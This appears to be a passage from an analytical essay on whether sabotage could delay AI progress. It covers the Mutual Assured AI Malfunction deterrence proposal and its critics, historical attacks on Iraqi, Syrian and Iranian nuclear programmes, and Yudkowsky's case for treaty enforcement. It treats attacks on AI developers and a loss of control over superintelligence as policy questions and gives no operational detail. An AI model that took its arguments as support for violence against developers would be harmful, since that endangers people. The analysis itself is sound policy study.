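The earlier example, in which the world's compute grows from 100 units to 250 in a year, shows roughly what such losses would mean for AI. If one supplier with a fifth of the market lost two months of output, the world would end the year 5 units short, or about eight days behind. If every supplier lost two months, it would end the year 25 units short, or about six weeks behind. AI progress would probably be delayed less than compute, unless the shortage fell mainly on the leading developers.

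These accidents are an imperfect guide to a deliberate attack because insurers paid for some of the damage, competitors and customers helped, and staff had no reason to fear for their lives. The sample is also small and consists of large companies whose troubles made the news, whereas a small supplier that never recovered might have attracted much less attention.

### When recovery was quick and when it was slow

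The size of the initial damage is a poor predictor of recovery time. Bombers hit three-quarters of the buildings in Germany's main aircraft plants but set them back only two months, while one fire closed an audio-chip plant for more than a year. Recovery depended more on what the owners had left and how much they wanted to rebuild.

Slack helped in nearly every quick recovery. German factories had idle machines, and British households had luxuries to give up. The AI industry has little spare capacity in its chip factories and data centres, so it would find it harder than wartime Germany did to replace lost hardware immediately. But it uses a great deal of computing power on work it could postpone.

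Recovery also depended on demand. Owners rebuilt quickly when the product was valuable, as with power looms and microcontrollers, and sometimes gave up when it was not, as with threshing machines. AI companies currently have strong commercial reasons to rebuild, but a collapse in investors' confidence could weaken those reasons, which would slow recovery from the same physical loss.

Governments often decided the outcome. They hanged machine-breakers, found workers for ruined factories and gave Huntingdon a bank account. In each case the state sided with the industry, and it would almost certainly do the same if someone attacked an AI company.

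Recovery was slowest where the damage kept recurring. Leuna's engineers could restart their plant in days, but they could not keep it running while an air force bombed it every few weeks. None of the private campaigns described here came close to that pressure, and police and courts eventually broke up the most persistent of them.

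## Whether states could do what individuals cannot

States ran the air forces that kept Germany's fuel plants shut, and a state today could also attack AI developers repeatedly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states could sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter each of them from racing ahead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems.

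"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that a state trying to dominate others through AI would face sabotage of its AI projects by rival states. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. If the paper is right, states could disrupt AI development even if individuals cannot.

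### The reasoning behind MAIM

Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and no other state is close. If the state keeps control of the system, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a defence against their nuclear missiles. If it loses control, the system could threaten everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a promise of peaceful use would not reassure them, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

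They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. During a recursion, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
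2. China therefore disrupts American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of 70 per cent. The other two get 60 per cent each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney presents this 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the second premise already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of the delay is 42 per cent on these numbers, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. The probabilities are one analyst's judgements. Adding ten points to each would raise the 25 per cent figure to 39, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15.

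Delaying American AI is also different from delaying the field. If China stopped every American developer but carried on with its own work, the field would be set back only by China's lag, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average. MAIM can produce a longer delay only if it leads both countries to restrain themselves. Delaney thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

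### Detecting a dangerous project

A state has to know that a rival is close to superintelligence before it can decide to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but they have more trouble noticing a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and a foreign agency would have to watch all of them.

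Arnold describes two possible mistakes. China might buy a large number of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. American agencies might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. More spying would reduce both risks, but the spies might also learn how to catch up with a rival while finding out how close it is.

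Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has also criticised the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also thinks that waiting for a recursion before intervening would be far too late. AI systems already help with programming and research, and a developer could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

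Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because a vague threshold is much riskier when the evidence is also poor. Everyone would notice if an attack shut down the American power grid, whereas a state practising MAIM has to act before the harm occurs, relying on its own estimate of what a rival is about to do.

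### Whether sabotage would stop the work

Several critics argue that redundancy would also limit what states could do. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a country can rebuild its data centres and move training to other sites, and might also learn to spread training over many places or put it underground. MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without preventing it from succeeding. In war games about AI, the players representing the United States and China have often secretly sabotaged each other, and both sides have kept making progress, but more slowly. One essayist had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even open military strikes, halted AI development. The results of these games depend on what their designers and players already believe, so they are only slightly better evidence than expert opinion.

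Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. A state that stops its programme to avoid an attack loses roughly what the attack would have destroyed, so it may as well carry on. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

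Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money and effort protecting its projects, leaving less for research. If the threat applied mainly to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the state might choose safer ones. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centres, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable case that sabotage could slow a project, but Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of what the critics say about stopping one. Their argument also depends on rivals being willing to go further when the first measures fail, which RAND's analysts doubt.

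Governments can also change how much redundancy there is. Supporters of MAIM want states to leave AI projects somewhat exposed, so that rivals feel able to stop them and have less reason to panic. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each disperse and defend its systems and add spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, and they say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. If governments build this resilience, attacks on AI will achieve less, whoever carries them out.

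### The danger of escalation

A threat can fail because the state making it fears the response. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. But if sabotage only delays a project, as MIRI expects, a state that wants to deter a determined rival has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which makes a wider war more likely. Rehman and colleagues warn that constant suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

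Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to the first claim. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than cooperation. When the United States and China play it once, they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

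Countries deal with each other many times, which can change the result. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each side and mutual sabotage is worth 1, while a state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 points that year and mutual sabotage ever after. If *p* is the chance that the game continues for another year, restraint pays when

3 / (1 − p) ≥ 4 + p / (1 − p)

which means that *p* must be at least one third. The numbers are only an illustration and are not Root's. They show why beliefs about the speed of AI progress matter so much. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the contest next year sees little future cooperation to lose. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven across different fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete superiority. If leaders share that expectation, they have less reason to attack.

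### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has openly tried MAIM, but Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and analysts have argued for decades about how much the attacks delayed them.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making America's job easier.

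Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the attack closed the plutonium route and forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult. But it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was a poor source of bomb material because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

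The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the Osirak reactor. If Saddam was already determined to build a bomb, the raid delayed him. If he was only keeping the option open, the raid may have sped up his efforts to build one, until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped him. The delay from an attack could therefore be negative, a possibility the earlier formulas leave out.

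Attacks do not always have this effect. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help, and a civil war began there four years later.

Iran's programme was larger and more dispersed. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. MIRI cites an estimate that the worm affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the wider sabotage effort had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts were sceptical because Iran's output soon recovered. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of serious delay was inconclusive, and that Iran may even have gained by learning where it was vulnerable.

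Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Over roughly the same two years, Iran's total production of low-enriched uranium more than doubled. The killings may still have had an effect, because some of the men did work other than enrichment. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons research. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more highly enriched uranium and less access for inspectors. The law was also a response to American sanctions, but the killing did not make Iran more cautious.

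In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Officials soon gave very different estimates of the damage.

| Source | Estimated effect of the June 2025 strikes |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | A delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Some enrichment could resume within months |
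| US Department of Defense, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Director of the CIA | Several key sites would take years to rebuild |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because they measure different things. Iran could resume some enrichment within months and still need years to rebuild a whole site. Analysts also did not know how much enriched uranium had survived. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was. The governments that ordered the attack had a political interest in a high estimate of the delay.

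Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the June war. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said losing the whole group had set the programme back by a number of years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said strikes could not destroy knowledge that Iran had built up over decades. Both claims depend on how many other people had the same skills, which is hard to check from outside Iran.

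The United States and Israel attacked Iran again about eight months later, at the end of February 2026. They had aims besides the nuclear programme, including Iran's missiles, so the war's effect on the programme is hard to separate from the rest of the damage. The war also spread to countries that had not started it, and Iran's response included the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

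An agreement negotiated in 2015 removed more of Iran's nuclear programme than Stuxnet did. Iran took out about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began gradually exceeding the limits it had set in 2019.

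These cases probably make sabotage look more effective than it would be against AI. Iran's opponents feared an Iranian bomb, which only Iran could build, so any time Iran lost delayed it. No rival company was a few months behind with the same product. Even so, most estimates of the delay range from a few months to a couple of years, and attackers repeatedly returned to the same programme.

### The charge of inconsistency

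In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that states upholding a ban on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents say this contradicts his claim that private violence is futile. He replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he meant states using force to protect a ban that was already working, not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one data centre while all the others kept running.

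Part of his reply is the moral argument that lawful force is predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying the law, whereas nobody can plan around the violence of strangers. One reader objected that governments can be capricious too, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from the norms the king had broken. The objection is a fair challenge to treating all state force as lawful, but it has no bearing on whether force would delay AI progress.

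The practical part follows from the earlier formula, delay = min(P, L), where P is now the time an attacked project needs to recover and L is the time until another project gets equally far. If an attack stops one developer for a year in today's industry, the field loses much less than a year, because L is short. Now suppose that one state secretly builds a large data centre while every other country observes a ban. If another violator would need five years to get as far, and the attacked project needs a year to recover, destroying the data centre delays the technology by the full year. The states enforcing the ban can also act again if the violator rebuilds.

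Yudkowsky can therefore hold both views without contradiction. Redundancy makes an attack on one site ineffective while the others keep running, but a ban that everyone else obeys would shut the others down. The formula would give the same result if a private person attacked the illegal data centre, but governments would already be enforcing the ban, and he sees little point in adding any other kind of force.

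### What enforcement would require

The answer depends on L being long, which requires the leading countries to stop their own developers. An airstrike may be a believable threat against a small violator, but hardly against the United States or China. If either left the treaty, the others would be back in the situation MAIM describes.

Yudkowsky's model is the effort to limit nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. It has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep their weapons and the other members agree not to acquire any. A ban on superhuman AI would require the leading countries to give up something that they are already building and that their companies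 expect to make a lot of money from.

Enforcement also requires inspectors to find violations early. The draft treaty from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The small number of chip manufacturers would make this easier. MIRI also recommends setting limits on chip production or large concentrations of compute, because these are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Such limits would mean losing or postponing some of AI's benefits.

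The ban would also have to keep up with the falling need for compute. At the past rate, halving about every eight months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 after five years. The ban would probably slow that trend, which comes from an industry that spends billions on research. But unless the ban also restricted research, its limit on chips would have to keep falling.

Finally, a violator has to believe the threat. Yudkowsky considers a case in which North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He doubts North Korea would answer a conventional strike with a nuclear one, and he thinks the danger from superhuman AI would justify the risk. He wants governments to state their intentions plainly, because he believes misread warnings contributed to the German invasion of Poland in 1939 and the Iraqi invasion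 of Kuwait in 1990. A government that considered AI much less dangerous would not accept the same risk of nuclear war, so its threat would be less convincing.

### A state that acts without a treaty

A state acting alone has far more power than an individual and can keep a project shut for longer, which increases P, but L stays short while other countries continue. A state could make L longer by disrupting all its rivals and stopping its own developers. RAND's analysts think that a state could not disrupt even one great power without nuclear weapons, and the Iraqi case suggests that the countries attacked might respond by trying harder.

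A state can also offer to limit its own AI, accept inspections and stop its sabotage if its rival does the same. Supporters of MAIM hope that threats will lead to such an agreement. Someone who attacks an AI company has nothing comparable to offer and cannot make the company's competitors stop in return.
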